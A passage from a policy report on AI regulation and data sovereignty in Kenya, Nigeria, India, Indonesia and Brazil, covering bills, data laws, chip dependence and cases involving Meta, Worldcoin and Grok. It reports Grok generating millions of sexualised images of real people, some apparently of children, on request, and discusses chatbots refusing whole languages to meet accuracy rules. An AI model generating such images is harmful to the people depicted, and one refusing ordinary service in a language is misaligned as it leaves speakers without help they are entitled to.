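In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a University of Nairobi briefing, Latif (2026) criticises Nyamu's bill for addressing AI's effects on individuals but not on the country. Nigeria's legislators have almost the opposite priority. One of the two bills that Adaramola analyses in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* would require foreign companies that train models on Nigerian data to pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into a national AI fund and do at least 30% of their research on such data in Nigeria. These industrial policy measures would be hard to enforce because most developers don't disclose what they train on.

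The other Nigerian bill is closer to Kenya's. It would let the government's technology agency, NITDA, audit AI systems and suspend any that posed an imminent risk. Fines could reach 10 million naira (about $7,300) or 2% of a company's annual revenue in Nigeria.

India's government has decided against a general AI law for now. Its guidelines of November 2025 recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures. But it has also amended its binding rules for internet platforms. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order instead of 36. Companies whose tools generate such images, audio or video must also take technical steps to stop users from making unlawful ones, such as sexual images of people who haven't consented. This requirement probably affects what AI products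 produce more directly than any other rule now in force in the five countries.

#### Indonesia and the American companies

Indonesia's government, unlike India's, plans a general AI law, but it is at an early stage. In November 2026 Dave Laksono, deputy chair of the parliamentary committee that covers communications, asked for an AI law to be included in the 2027 legislative programme. Bob Hasan, who chairs the body that draws up the programme, replied that the law would go on the medium-term list instead of the short-term one unless it had an academic draft, the background study that accompanies a bill. According to Putra, Laksono's committee is also still working on cybersecurity and broadcasting bills. MLex reported in July that the government wants to put its presidential regulation into effect before it drafts a law.

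The delay gives companies more time to lobby. Juwita reported in June 2026 that the government was under pressure from large American technology companies as the rules neared launch. The drafts set broad principles for AI while trying to attract investment in talent and infrastructure. The companies would like that combination, but a government that wanted their data centres might have chosen it without being lobbied. Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the roadmap, according to one of its drafters. If the ministry published the companies' submissions alongside successive drafts, others could judge their influence.

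Communications minister Meutya Hafid still insists that AI development must stay under Indonesia's control, according to Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026). Her ministry has so far best demonstrated that control by using a much older rule.

### What happened when governments intervened

The table lists the main interventions in Brazil, India and Indonesia. "Place reached" refers to the five places where someone can change what a user gets: training data, trained parameters, standing instructions, output filters and the product's availability.

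| Intervention | Legal basis | Place reached | Where the change applied | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: order against Meta's AI training, July 2024 | Data protection law | Training data, then availability | Brazil | Two months, with some lasting conditions |
| India: advisory on AI models, March 2024 | Platform rules, doubtfully | Perhaps instructions or filters | India and other countries | The strictest demand lasted two weeks |
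| India: notice over Grok, January 2026 | Platform law | Posts and accounts, perhaps filters | Partly worldwide | Unclear |
| Indonesia: block on Grok, January 2026 | Rules for online services | Availability | Indonesia | Three weeks |
| Brazil: demands over Grok, January and February 2026 | Data protection and consumer law | Output filters | Worldwide, according to X | Failures continued into February |
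| Brazil: ban on voting advice, March 2026 | Electoral court rules | Instructions or filters, if companies comply | Brazil | Some chatbots were still breaking it in April |

None of these clearly changed a model's trained parameters. A company that has to change a chatbot quickly will usually add a filter or an instruction, because retraining is slower and harder to confine to one country.

#### Meta's training data

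In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on its Brazilian users' personal data. Meta had just changed its privacy policy to allow this for public posts on Facebook and Instagram. ANPD objected that Meta had told users too little, made it hard to opt out and neglected the risks to children. It threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Meta called the decision a step backwards for innovation, but stopped the training and withdrew its generative AI features from Brazil.

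ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out form, wait 30 days before using anyone's data and leave out data from under-18s for the time being. Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October. The ban therefore got Brazilians better terms but delayed their access to the product by a few months.

The order probably made no noticeable difference to how well Meta's models write Portuguese, because plenty of Portuguese text is available elsewhere. The effect could be larger for a language such as Guarani, because social media posts may make up a substantial share of its online text. A similar order would protect Guarani speakers' privacy but leave developers with even less text for training models.

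#### India's advisory

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. The deputy IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. A week later, on 1 March, the ministry responded with an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told them to label such models, prevent bias and threats to the electoral process, and report back within 15 days.

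The ministry cited its rules for internet platforms, which contain no licensing scheme for AI models, so it probably could not require permission. Developers protested, and Chandrasekhar said that start-ups were exempt. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that still required labels but not permission.

Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem, and on 12 March it announced that Gemini would decline election questions in India. The advisory may have brought this restriction forward or made it broader, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Google had said in December 2023 that it would restrict such answers before the American election, and it applied similar limits in other countries that were voting.

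#### Grok's sexualised images

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress or sexualise photos of real people, and it often did. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced more than three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

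India acted first, on 2 January 2026, when its IT ministry gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content, review Grok's safeguards and report what it had done. The ministry warned that X could otherwise lose its "safe harbour", which protects platforms from liability for what users post. Indian officials later said that X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. Blocking posts and deleting accounts did not by itself prevent Grok from making new images.

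On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry called the tool's sexualised images a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that forbids online services from carrying prohibited content. The block lasted three weeks (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*).

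In return, X promised in writing to strengthen technical safeguards, limit certain features and set up procedures for handling incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). In Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the official in charge, Alexander Sabar, described the promise as "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry therefore had a plan from X before it restored access, but that plan is not evidence that Grok had changed.

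On 20 January Brazil's ANPD, federal prosecutors and national consumer agency jointly told X to stop Grok making such images. X's Brazilian subsidiary replied on 27 January that the company had introduced a worldwide block a week earlier, removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. The authorities ran their own tests and found that the failures continued. Reuters reporters also tested Grok with photos of themselves, and it produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. On 11 February the authorities ordered X to prove within five days that it had put safeguards in place and to send monthly figures, or risk daily fines.

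In mid-January X announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing for any user. It also said it would stop users generating such images of real people in places where they were illegal, so it could evidently vary Grok's behaviour by country. Malaysia, Britain, the European Union and California were also pressing the company that month, so nobody can say how much Brazil, India or Indonesia contributed to the changes. The worldwide restriction on editing photos also covered Kenya and Nigeria, whose governments had taken no action.

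Brazil has issued decrees that impose new duties on AI applications and app stores, and ANPD, the country's data protection authority, has begun monitoring whether companies are ready to comply.

#### Voting advice

Brazil's most direct attempt to control what chatbots tell people came from its electoral court, the TSE. In March 2026 the court banned chatbots from ranking, recommending or giving opinions on candidates in that year's elections, as ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) explains. The ban applies even when a user asks for a suggestion, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*.

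A developer could try to comply by giving its chatbot a single standing instruction, at almost no cost. Yet in April chatbots were still telling Brazilians who the best candidate was, according to *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. The rules were weeks old and the vote was six months away, so this is weak evidence about how chatbots behaved by October.

In July 2026 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) ordered internet companies, including providers of generative AI, to submit compliance plans. The TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) sets out what the plans must contain. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) lists filters on Grok's training data, prompts and outputs, along with rules for refusing requests. It also describes an election policy under which X withholds unlawful posts only in Brazil. Such plans at least give officials specific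 measures to test.

### Why some governments get more than others

The fines alone don't explain why companies comply. If Meta had ignored ANPD for the whole 59 days of the ban, it would have owed:

59 × 50,000 = 2.95 million reais

That is roughly half a million dollars, which Meta earned about every two minutes in 2024. Meta presumably cared more about its place in a market with well over 100 million users and about what might follow, since Brazilian judges had temporarily blocked WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016.

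**Market size** matters because a company compares the cost of a change with what it would lose by leaving. India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, so OpenAI will accept a lot of paperwork to stay there. Companies would lose less by leaving Kenya. If Nyamu's bill required an expensive change, some might not offer their products there, but Kenyan start-ups would still have to comply.

Threatening to **block** a product can make up for a small market, but only if people can live without the product. Indonesia could switch off Grok for three weeks because most Indonesians who use AI have other chatbots. Blocking ChatGPT would annoy many more people, and blocking WhatsApp would cut off small traders and families who rely on it every day. The threat is therefore weakest against the companies that matter most. (People can also get around many blocks with a virtual private network, though those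 with little money or technical skill are less likely to have one.)

A **local office** gives a regulator someone to summon. X's subsidiary in Brazil told the authorities in January that it had no technical or legal means to intervene in how the platform works, and made the same argument about Grok in its election plan. Legal experts told Dias that Brazilian courts have long rejected this kind of defence. In 2024, when Elon Musk refused to suspend certain accounts, the Supreme Court suspended X throughout Brazil and took money from the accounts of Starlink, his satellite internet company, to pay X's fines. X returned more than five weeks later, after complying, paying and appointing a legal representative. Kenya's proposed penalties for directors would work only if Kenyan police could reach a company's directors.

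A regulator needs staff who can test a product, because otherwise it has to take the company's word for it. Inspectors at Brazil's ANPD had tested Grok repeatedly before the January demand, and later tests gave the authorities grounds to reject X's assurances. ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado* describes the body's conversion into a full regulatory agency, which a law confirmed in February 2026. Kenya has no AI commissioner yet, and the office would need people who can audit a model as well as people who can draft guidelines.

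**Trade pressure** makes it harder for these governments to regulate AI models. In July 2025 Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing among other complaints Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. The same month, Indonesia promised to address barriers to digital trade as part of a deal for lower tariffs. Brazil still confronted X six months later, and Indonesia still blocked Grok, so the pressure was not decisive in a scandal over sexual images of children. It may have more influence over an audit clause that few voters have heard of.

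### Could the same powers serve censorship?

These governments have already done so, or come very close. India's 2024 advisory referred to bias and elections, but it followed a model's unflattering answer about Prime Minister Modi. If the permission requirement had survived, every company seeking approval for a model would have known which answer led to the advisory, and nobody would have needed to order the company to protect the prime minister.

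Nigeria's suspension of Twitter is a clearer warning, though it didn't involve AI. The government suspended the platform for seven months from June 2021, two days after the company deleted a threatening post by President Muhammadu Buhari. A West African regional court later ruled the suspension unlawful. A Nigerian agency with the power to suspend AI systems could use it to stop a dangerous medical chatbot, but could also misuse it to block one that accurately summarised corruption allegations.

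Brazil's election rules are more defensible, because they apply to all candidates and come from a court. But they ban any form of favouring or disfavouring a candidate, which is so broad that a cautious company may also refuse to compare the candidates' plans for schools. That would be a loss for a voter who finds party manifestos hard to read. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression group, warns about another part of the rules, which reverses the burden of proof for irregular synthetic content and could make it risky to publish lawful satire. X lists politically motivated government requests among its election risks, although it rates that risk as low and has an obvious interest in raising the issue.

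The counterargument is that people also need protection from companies, and requests without penalties often fail. When Brazil's authorities first issued only a recommendation about Grok, the consumer group Idec compared it to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". X then declared the problem solved while Grok was still producing the images. Voluntary guidelines do little for a woman whose neighbour has made a fake nude photo of her, and if she is poor, she probably can't sue a company in California.

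This reply is convincing for harms that are specific and easy to check. Anyone can test whether a chatbot will undress someone in a photo, and banning this gives officials little room to punish criticism. "Bias" and "threats to the electoral process" are much vaguer, and the people who interpret them often face elections themselves. Governments should therefore have strong powers over a short list of defined harms, and every order should be public and open to appeal in court. Blocks should expire unless a judge renews them. India's three-hour deadline does worse by this standard, because a company with so little time will usually delete content before checking whether the law requires it.

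### Does any law require good service in a small language?

No law or bill in the five countries appears to require an AI company to serve speakers of minority languages adequately. Kenya's bill comes closest. Its commissioner would promote "equitable access" to AI's benefits and publish ethical guidelines covering discrimination and inclusion. Breaching the guidelines would be an offence if it led to discrimination or harm. Kenya's constitution already prohibits discrimination on grounds of language, so a commissioner could perhaps argue that a health chatbot that works in English but not in Turkana is unlawful. The minister could also make rules on the diversity of datasets. Using these provisions to protect minority-language speakers would depend on future officials interpreting them generously.

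Existing language laws mostly cover paperwork. India's data protection act will entitle people to read a request for consent in English or any of the 22 official languages. A Bodo speaker will be able to read in Bodo what a company wants to do with her data, but she will have no right to a useful answer from a model in that language. Indonesian law requires product information in Indonesian and permits regional languages without requiring them.

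Legislators have good reason to hesitate, since a legal deadline can't make a model fluent in Kanuri. Suppose a law required at least 80% accuracy in every language a chatbot supports, and one chatbot scored 65% in Kanuri. The cheapest way to comply would be to make it refuse to answer in Kanuri. Refusing might be right for questions about drug doses, but for most other questions, Kanuri speakers would lose a mediocre service and get nothing in return.

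A duty to publish results would be safer. According to EY, Kenya's bill would already make companies disclose their systems' limitations, and regulations could specify that these include error rates in each language the company claims to support. A health ministry that buys a chatbot has more power than a disclosure rule would provide, because it can refuse to pay until the chatbot passes a test in the languages its patients speak.

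## Who controls the data and the machines?

All five countries now have data protection laws. A regulator in Nigeria and a civil society group in Kenya have won cases against foreign technology companies. The governments have much less control over the machines, because they depend on foreign chips and often on foreign cloud software and models. Ministries and regulators hold most of the control that these countries have gained, while speakers of small languages, patients and the workers who label training data have gained little.

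### Four kinds of control

People use "data sovereignty" for at least four things, and a country can have one without the others.

| Kind of control | Example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage inside the country | Google runs Gemini in Indian data centres | An American company still controls the model |
| Legal jurisdiction | Indonesia's data law covers foreign companies that handle Indonesians' data | The data and the machines may be in California |
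| Community ownership | South African researchers release isiXhosa speech under a licence meant to benefit its speakers | The speakers have no chips to train a model on |
| Ability to run a system without a foreign supplier | A Kenyan clinic runs a downloaded model on its own computer | Patients may have no say over their data |

The easiest control for a government to require is that data be stored inside the country, a rule known as data residency. But this achieves little by itself. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that foreign companies may still access and manage data that the law keeps inside a country. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, also lets American investigators demand data from American companies wherever they store it. A Brazilian hospital that moves its records from Virginia to São Paulo but keeps the same American supplier may get a faster connection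 but little more control over those records.

A country's data law can apply far beyond the data stored within its borders. Indonesia's law covers any organisation whose handling of personal data has legal consequences in Indonesia or affects Indonesians abroad (Conflict of Laws, *Cross-border personal data transfers*, 2026). But a legal right is of limited use if a supplier can act before a court does. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara had paid for the services, and Indian law did not require the cut-off. The company sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored access within days.

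Nayara got its old supplier back, which was easier than moving to a new one. Tran writes that leaving a cloud company can involve rewriting applications, transferring large datasets, rebuilding fine-tuned models and retraining staff. A ministry can have the legal right to leave but be unable to do so without interrupting a service.

### Five laws, unevenly enforced

| Country and year | Transfers of personal data abroad | Largest administrative fine | Enforcement |
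|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2018 | To approved countries, or with safeguards such as standard contracts | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation | Active regulator |
| Kenya, 2019 | With proof of safeguards; the minister can require some processing in Kenya | Sh5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | Active commissioner |
| Indonesia, 2022 | To approved countries, with safeguards or, rarely, by consent | 2% of revenue | No authority as of September 2026 |
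| India, 2023 | Allowed unless the government restricts a country | ₹250 crore (roughly $30 million) | Most duties start in May 2027 |
| Nigeria, 2023 | To countries with adequate protection, or on other listed grounds | 10 million naira or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher | Active commission |

Kenya caps a company's fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of its revenue, whichever is lower, while Nigeria uses whichever is higher. For a company that earns $100 million a year in each country, the largest possible fine would be $2 million in Nigeria and about $39,000 in Kenya.

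India's law restricts data transfers the least. It also largely exempts data that people have made public themselves, so a developer could probably train a model on Indians' public posts. Brazil's regulator temporarily stopped Meta from doing this with Brazilians' posts.

Indonesia issued detailed rules on personal data before it had a body that could enforce them. The government signed the regulation on 16 July 2026, but it circulated publicly only in late August, according to The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026). The authorities can impose sanctions from 16 January 2027, according to *PDP Law Updates*, a briefing from the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia. The late release left companies less than five months to prepare instead of the intended six.

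The regulation offers companies several ways to send data abroad, but most depend on a data protection authority that the government has yet to create. The authority has to list the approved countries, issue the standard contracts and approve any rules a corporate group writes for itself. Consent is enough only for one-off transfers that involve few people, so a company whose chatbot routinely sends Indonesians' questions to an American server probably can't rely on consent.

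The draft regulation to create Indonesia's data protection authority became public in February 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia’s PDP Law Updates*. The authority would begin with staff from the communications ministry. In July, deputy minister Nezar expected to finish the regulation within two months. He said the authority would be independent but would report to the president through the ministry (RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026)). This arrangement is awkward because the authority is supposed to police the government's own use of data.

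### Meta in Nigeria and Worldcoin in Kenya

Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million in July 2024. After a 38-month investigation, it found that WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy gave Nigerians less choice than Europeans over how Meta used their data. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission separately fined Meta $32.8 million over its advertising and told it to seek approval before moving personal data out of the country. Meta called that condition unrealistic and warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. It stayed, and later in 2025 it reportedly paid the larger fine and settled its dispute with the commission.

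The larger fine, $220 million, is huge by the standards of these countries. At the $9,000 a day Brazil's regulator threatened over AI training, Meta would have taken 67 years to owe as much. The case suggests that a country doesn't need to be one of a company's most profitable markets to win. But a fine doesn't directly help WhatsApp's users, and a better measure of success would be whether Nigerians now get the same choices as Europeans.

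Kenya's best-known case involved Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that scans people's irises to give each a unique digital identity. In 2023 Kenyans queued to have their eyes scanned in return for cryptocurrency worth about $50. The government suspended the project that August. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society group, took the project to court. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that the project had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and that paying people had undermined their consent. The court gave the project seven days to delete the biometric data, under the data commissioner's supervision.

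The court was right to worry about the payment. Fifty dollars is worth far more to a family in Turkana than to a lawyer in Nairobi, so the people least able to complain later found the offer hardest to refuse. But the ruling came almost two years after the scans, and checking that no copies of the data remain is much harder than ordering a company to delete it.

### What the United States has asked for

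In its July 2025 trade deal with the United States, Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as a country that "provides adequate data protection", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). This would make it much easier for American companies to transfer Indonesians' personal data to the United States. The two governments signed the agreement on 19 February 2026. Indonesia also promised not to discriminate against American digital services, as Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including digital trade* reports.

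Indonesian law allows a country onto the approved list only if it protects data at least as well as Indonesia does. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so it isn't obvious that it qualifies. Rajah & Tann Asia argues that a trade agreement can't replace the formal assessment the new authority is supposed to carry out. That assessment seems to have little point if the government has already promised the result. A court challenge may not help much, because the Constitutional Court has ruled that the executive is responsible for such assessments.

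The promise does not yet seem to have legal force in Indonesia. Parliament must first decide whether the agreement needs its approval. Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described the agreement as "proposed" in October 2026. The new data regulation also leaves transfers to the United States unresolved.

In late November the US trade representative proposed new import tariffs on Indonesian goods, and Indonesia said it would seek talks (Antara News' *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff* (2026)). The proposal may give Indonesia reason to question what it gained from its promise on data.

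Rianto's *Between Trade and Trust* recommends that Indonesia pursue a reciprocal and enforceable privacy framework with the United States in the long term. This would serve Indonesians better than simple recognition because it could give them rights against an American company that misused their data. Indonesia may not have the bargaining power to get it.

In December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health deal that included terms on sharing health data. The deal was worth about $2.5 billion, of which the United States would provide $1.6 billion. A week later, after a petition from the Consumer Federation of Kenya, a High Court judge suspended the parts that would transfer medical and other sensitive health data. The order was temporary and did not decide whether the deal was lawful.

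The Kenyan government said it would share only aggregated data that did not identify patients. Aggregated data on HIV or malaria can help both countries direct medicine to the right places, and patients would suffer if the dispute delayed treatment. But a count of HIV cases in a small village may reveal who the patients are. Foreign companies might also profit from the data without Kenyan patients getting anything in return. A sensible compromise would be for Kenya to accept the money but publish exactly which tables it will share, withhold small counts and forbid commercial use without separate permission.

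### Chips, clouds, models and electricity

Brazil's federal government starts from a stronger position than most because it owns two large technology companies, Serpro and Dataprev. Their "government cloud" keeps official data in Brazil, in data centres that the state owns and staffs. But foreign companies, including Amazon, Google and Huawei, supply much of the technology, so the government would struggle to maintain the system for long if they withdrew.

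Brazil would also need more people who could run such systems. *Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Executive Branch* (Santos, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026), written by officials at the ministry that coordinates AI in government, reports a survey of 234 federal bodies. Of these, 165 said their digital infrastructure was insufficient for AI, and 170 had trouble hiring or keeping skilled staff. Only 51 said they obtained AI systems through state companies such as Serpro and Dataprev, while 127 built them with their own staff. A bigger state cloud would help with the infrastructure but do little about the staff shortage.

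*Digital sovereignty and AI governance* (Santos Júnior, 2026) distinguishes between the sovereignty that governments declare, the sovereignty they fund or legislate for, and the sovereignty they exercise. Brazil's AI plan declares sovereignty throughout but pursues it mostly through subsidised credit. About 2% of the plan's infrastructure investment goes to energy, which may be less worrying than it sounds because Brazil already gets nearly 90% of its electricity from renewable sources. In Nigeria, where the national grid collapses repeatedly, an equally small share would be a serious mistake, because blackouts, like foreign sanctions, can stop a domestically built model from running.

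The table compares Brazil's cloud with Sarvam's models.

| Layer | Brazil's government cloud | Sarvam's models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Imported | American designs, made mostly in Taiwan |
| Cloud | State-owned data centres with much foreign technology | Data centres in India |
| Base models | Mostly foreign | Sarvam's own |
| Electricity | Mostly domestic hydropower, wind and solar | Mostly domestic coal |

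Sarvam depends less on foreign models than Brazil's government does, but just as much on foreign chips. The IndiaAI Mission as a whole is just as dependent on foreign chips. One of its tenders included 1,050 of Google's AI chips, according to Singh and Sengupta.

That dependence gives the American government leverage. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, including all five in this report. The basic limit was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country over several years, though some data centres could have got permission for more. India has since arranged access to more than 38,000 chips, some of them less powerful than the H100. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

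Santos Júnior argues that America's sovereignty strategy includes both controlling other countries' access to technology and exporting a complete package of American AI. On 1 December 2026 the United States offered Indonesia cooperation on "secure" AI exports (Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)). This could give Indonesia a more reliable supply of chips, but it could also make it harder for the country to buy from China or resist American demands on data.

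These dependencies differ in how quickly they can cause harm. A cloud company or closed-model provider can cut off a customer within minutes, as Nayara discovered, whereas chips already in the country would keep working for years after an export ban. A government with a limited budget should therefore probably deal with cloud and model suppliers first. It could negotiate exit terms, keep copies of important data and test an open-weight model as a backup, all of which cost far less than a chip factory.

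### A formula for openness

Singh and Sengupta try to describe the trade-off between independence and openness mathematically, and apply their model to India. (They both work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity.) In the model, a government divides its budget between data (D), computing (C), models (M) and norms (N), which means building in local languages and values. Each gets a score from 0 to 1. For data, the score is:

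D = 1 − e^(−a × spending on data)

The constant *a* measures how well the country turns money into capacity. The formula assumes diminishing returns, so each extra rupee adds less than the one before. Computing and norms work the same way. Models also get a bonus if data and computing are both strong:

M = 1 − e^(−a × spending on models) + θ × D × C, up to a maximum of 1

Here θ (theta) sets the size of the bonus. A country that scores 0.8 on data and 0.2 on computing gets 0.16 × θ, while a country that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25 × θ. In this model, countries therefore get a larger bonus from building up data and computing together than from concentrating on one.

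Sovereignty, S, is a weighted average of the four scores. The government also chooses a level of openness, O, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (fully connected to the rest of the world). It tries to maximise:

welfare = α × S + (1 − α) × g × ln(1 + kO) − λ × p × O

The weight α (alpha) is how much the government cares about sovereignty compared with openness. The constants *g* and *k* determine the benefits of openness, and λ × *p* is the cost of being exposed to foreign suppliers. Openness is best where a little more of it would bring as much benefit as cost:

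best O = (1 − α) × g ÷ (λ × p) − 1 ÷ k

The government chooses 0 if the answer is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation or full openness is "rarely the best option". The formula alone does not support that conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let α be 0.7, *g* be 1 and *k* be 4.

| Cost of exposure (λ × p) | Formula gives | Best openness |
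|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 (fully open) |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.3 | −0.02 | 0 (isolated) |

With these numbers, a middle course is best only if the cost of exposure is between 0.24 and 1.2. Nobody has measured that cost for India, and the paper does not estimate the model's other constants either. Its conclusion about India rests on a judgement that the country has made a start on data and computing, has some momentum on norms and is weaker on AI models. The paper predates the release of Sarvam's large models, so the judgement about AI models is already somewhat out of date.

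They also propose a minimum return for spending. Older estimates put the cost to Indian society of raising one rupee in tax at 1.54 to 2.17 rupees. Dividing those figures by an α of 0.7 gives a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1. But the model measures sovereignty from 0 to 1, so officials can't use the threshold until somebody decides how many rupees a given gain is worth.

More fundamentally, the formula treats openness and sovereignty as if they did not affect each other. But India raises its computing score by buying American chips, which is a form of openness, and a country with a good domestic backup loses less when a foreign supplier leaves. The paper discusses both points but leaves them out of the formula.

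The practical advice is better than the formula. Singh and Sengupta suggest that India aim to keep more than 75% of its subsidised chips in use, with more than 40% of the booked hours tied to Indian-language data. Users were running only 22% of the chips covered by the official letter described earlier, so officials using this target would see a real problem. The paper also recommends exit clauses in cloud contracts, domestic backups for critical services and fine-tuned models for health, farming and welfare.

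### What speakers and data workers get

The government in this model has a single set of priorities. Singh and Sengupta recognise that real countries don't, and ask whose values and languages a sovereign system would embed. Tran also notes that national data collections can exclude minority knowledge, and that people may formally consent to the use of their data but have little influence over the models developers build from it.

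Some researchers have tried to give communities more control through licences. African legal scholars developed NOODL, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. It offers freer terms to users in Africa and other developing countries, and expects users elsewhere to give something back to the community. The Esethu framework, from South African researchers, began with recordings in isiXhosa. It aims to charge commercial users from outside Africa and spend the money on collecting more data.

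These licences are fairer than Bhashini's, which requires only that users give credit. But an unpaid fee is hard to detect, and a small community can't easily sue Google. Restrictions may also keep a language out of foreign models. Meta trained its speech model partly on open African recordings, and it might have skipped Kanuri if the licence had been complicated. Distinguishing users by location is also crude, since a rich Lagos bank could get better terms than a student in London.

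Licences that charge outsiders probably make the most sense for large, high-quality collections that a company would want to buy. For a language with only a few hours of recordings, speakers may gain more by letting a developer use them for free, provided the developer promises the speakers a working service.

Kenya's data workers have influenced foreign models more than most Kenyan officials have, but they have had very little control over them. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Nairobi had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, torture and murder for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects harmful text in ChatGPT. The workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, which was 11% to 16% of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. Sama said that the $12.50 covered all its costs.

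These workers did more to shape what ChatGPT refuses than Kenya's AI strategy has so far. But they were applying OpenAI's rules, so their work did not make the model reflect Kenyan values.

In 2023 more than 180 former Facebook moderators in Nairobi sued Meta and its contractors over their dismissal and working conditions. Doctors later diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear the claims against Meta, although the company had argued that it neither operated in Kenya nor employed the moderators.

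Companies can avoid stricter rules by moving the work to another country. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut out its Kenyan workers with little warning. The risk of losing work weakens the case for Kenya to impose expensive rules alone, but it could require cheap protections, such as written contracts, notice of dismissal and counselling for people who handle violent material. It could also require decent pay on projects that the state funds, because those are unlikely to move abroad.

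### Does state control protect citizens?

Nigeria's case against Meta is the best argument for giving the state more control, because no individual WhatsApp user could have made the company pay $220 million. Citizens also find it hard to influence foreign companies in other ways, since they cannot vote out Meta's board as they can a president.

But a government can use the same control against its own people. Indonesia's parliament approved the One Data law on 6 October 2026, according to Antara News' *DPR approves One Data Indonesia Bill to be enacted into law* (2026). The law creates "National Basic Data", which the state controls and uses for planning, budgets and social assistance. Faisol (2026) reports in *RUU Satu Data Indonesia Disahkan, Atur Transfer Data ke Luar Negeri* that the law also covers transfers of data abroad.

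Later that month, Antara News' *Prabowo meets drafting team to advance One Data Indonesia Law* (2026) still called the legislation a bill. But under Indonesia's constitution, a bill that parliament and the government have jointly approved becomes law after 30 days even if the president doesn't sign it. *Government targets two-month deadline for integrated data rules* (Khalisha, 2026) reports that the government had given itself two months to write the detailed rules, which will largely determine who can see which data.

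Sturman Panjaitan, a member of parliament who helped to draft the law, argued that bad data leads to misdirected aid and that "justice itself is compromised". A poor family missing from the records may indeed get no help. The law also lets people report suspected misuse. But Indonesian identity cards record a person's religion. If the new system links that field to addresses, benefits and other records, officials could use it to list a district's religious minorities.

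Indonesia's government has already used its control over digital services against a minority region. It slowed and then cut off mobile internet access during protests in Papua in 2019, and a Jakarta court later ruled this unlawful. India's data protection law lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order, so Kashmiris might reasonably worry more about those agencies than about Google.

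State control is safest where courts and regulators can also stop the state. Kenya does best by this measure, despite its tiny fines. Its High Court ruled against Worldcoin and suspended the data terms of the government's own health agreement. In 2020 it halted a national identity database until the government had proper safeguards. That case was brought partly by Nubians, a minority who have long struggled to get identity documents.

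Indonesia could get some of the same protection by having its data authority report directly to parliament instead of through a ministry. The One Data rules could also bar officials from recording religion where they don't need it, and require them to log every search so that people can find out who has looked them up. A fine against a government department would be a good early sign that the protection is working.

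## Do AI services help poor people?

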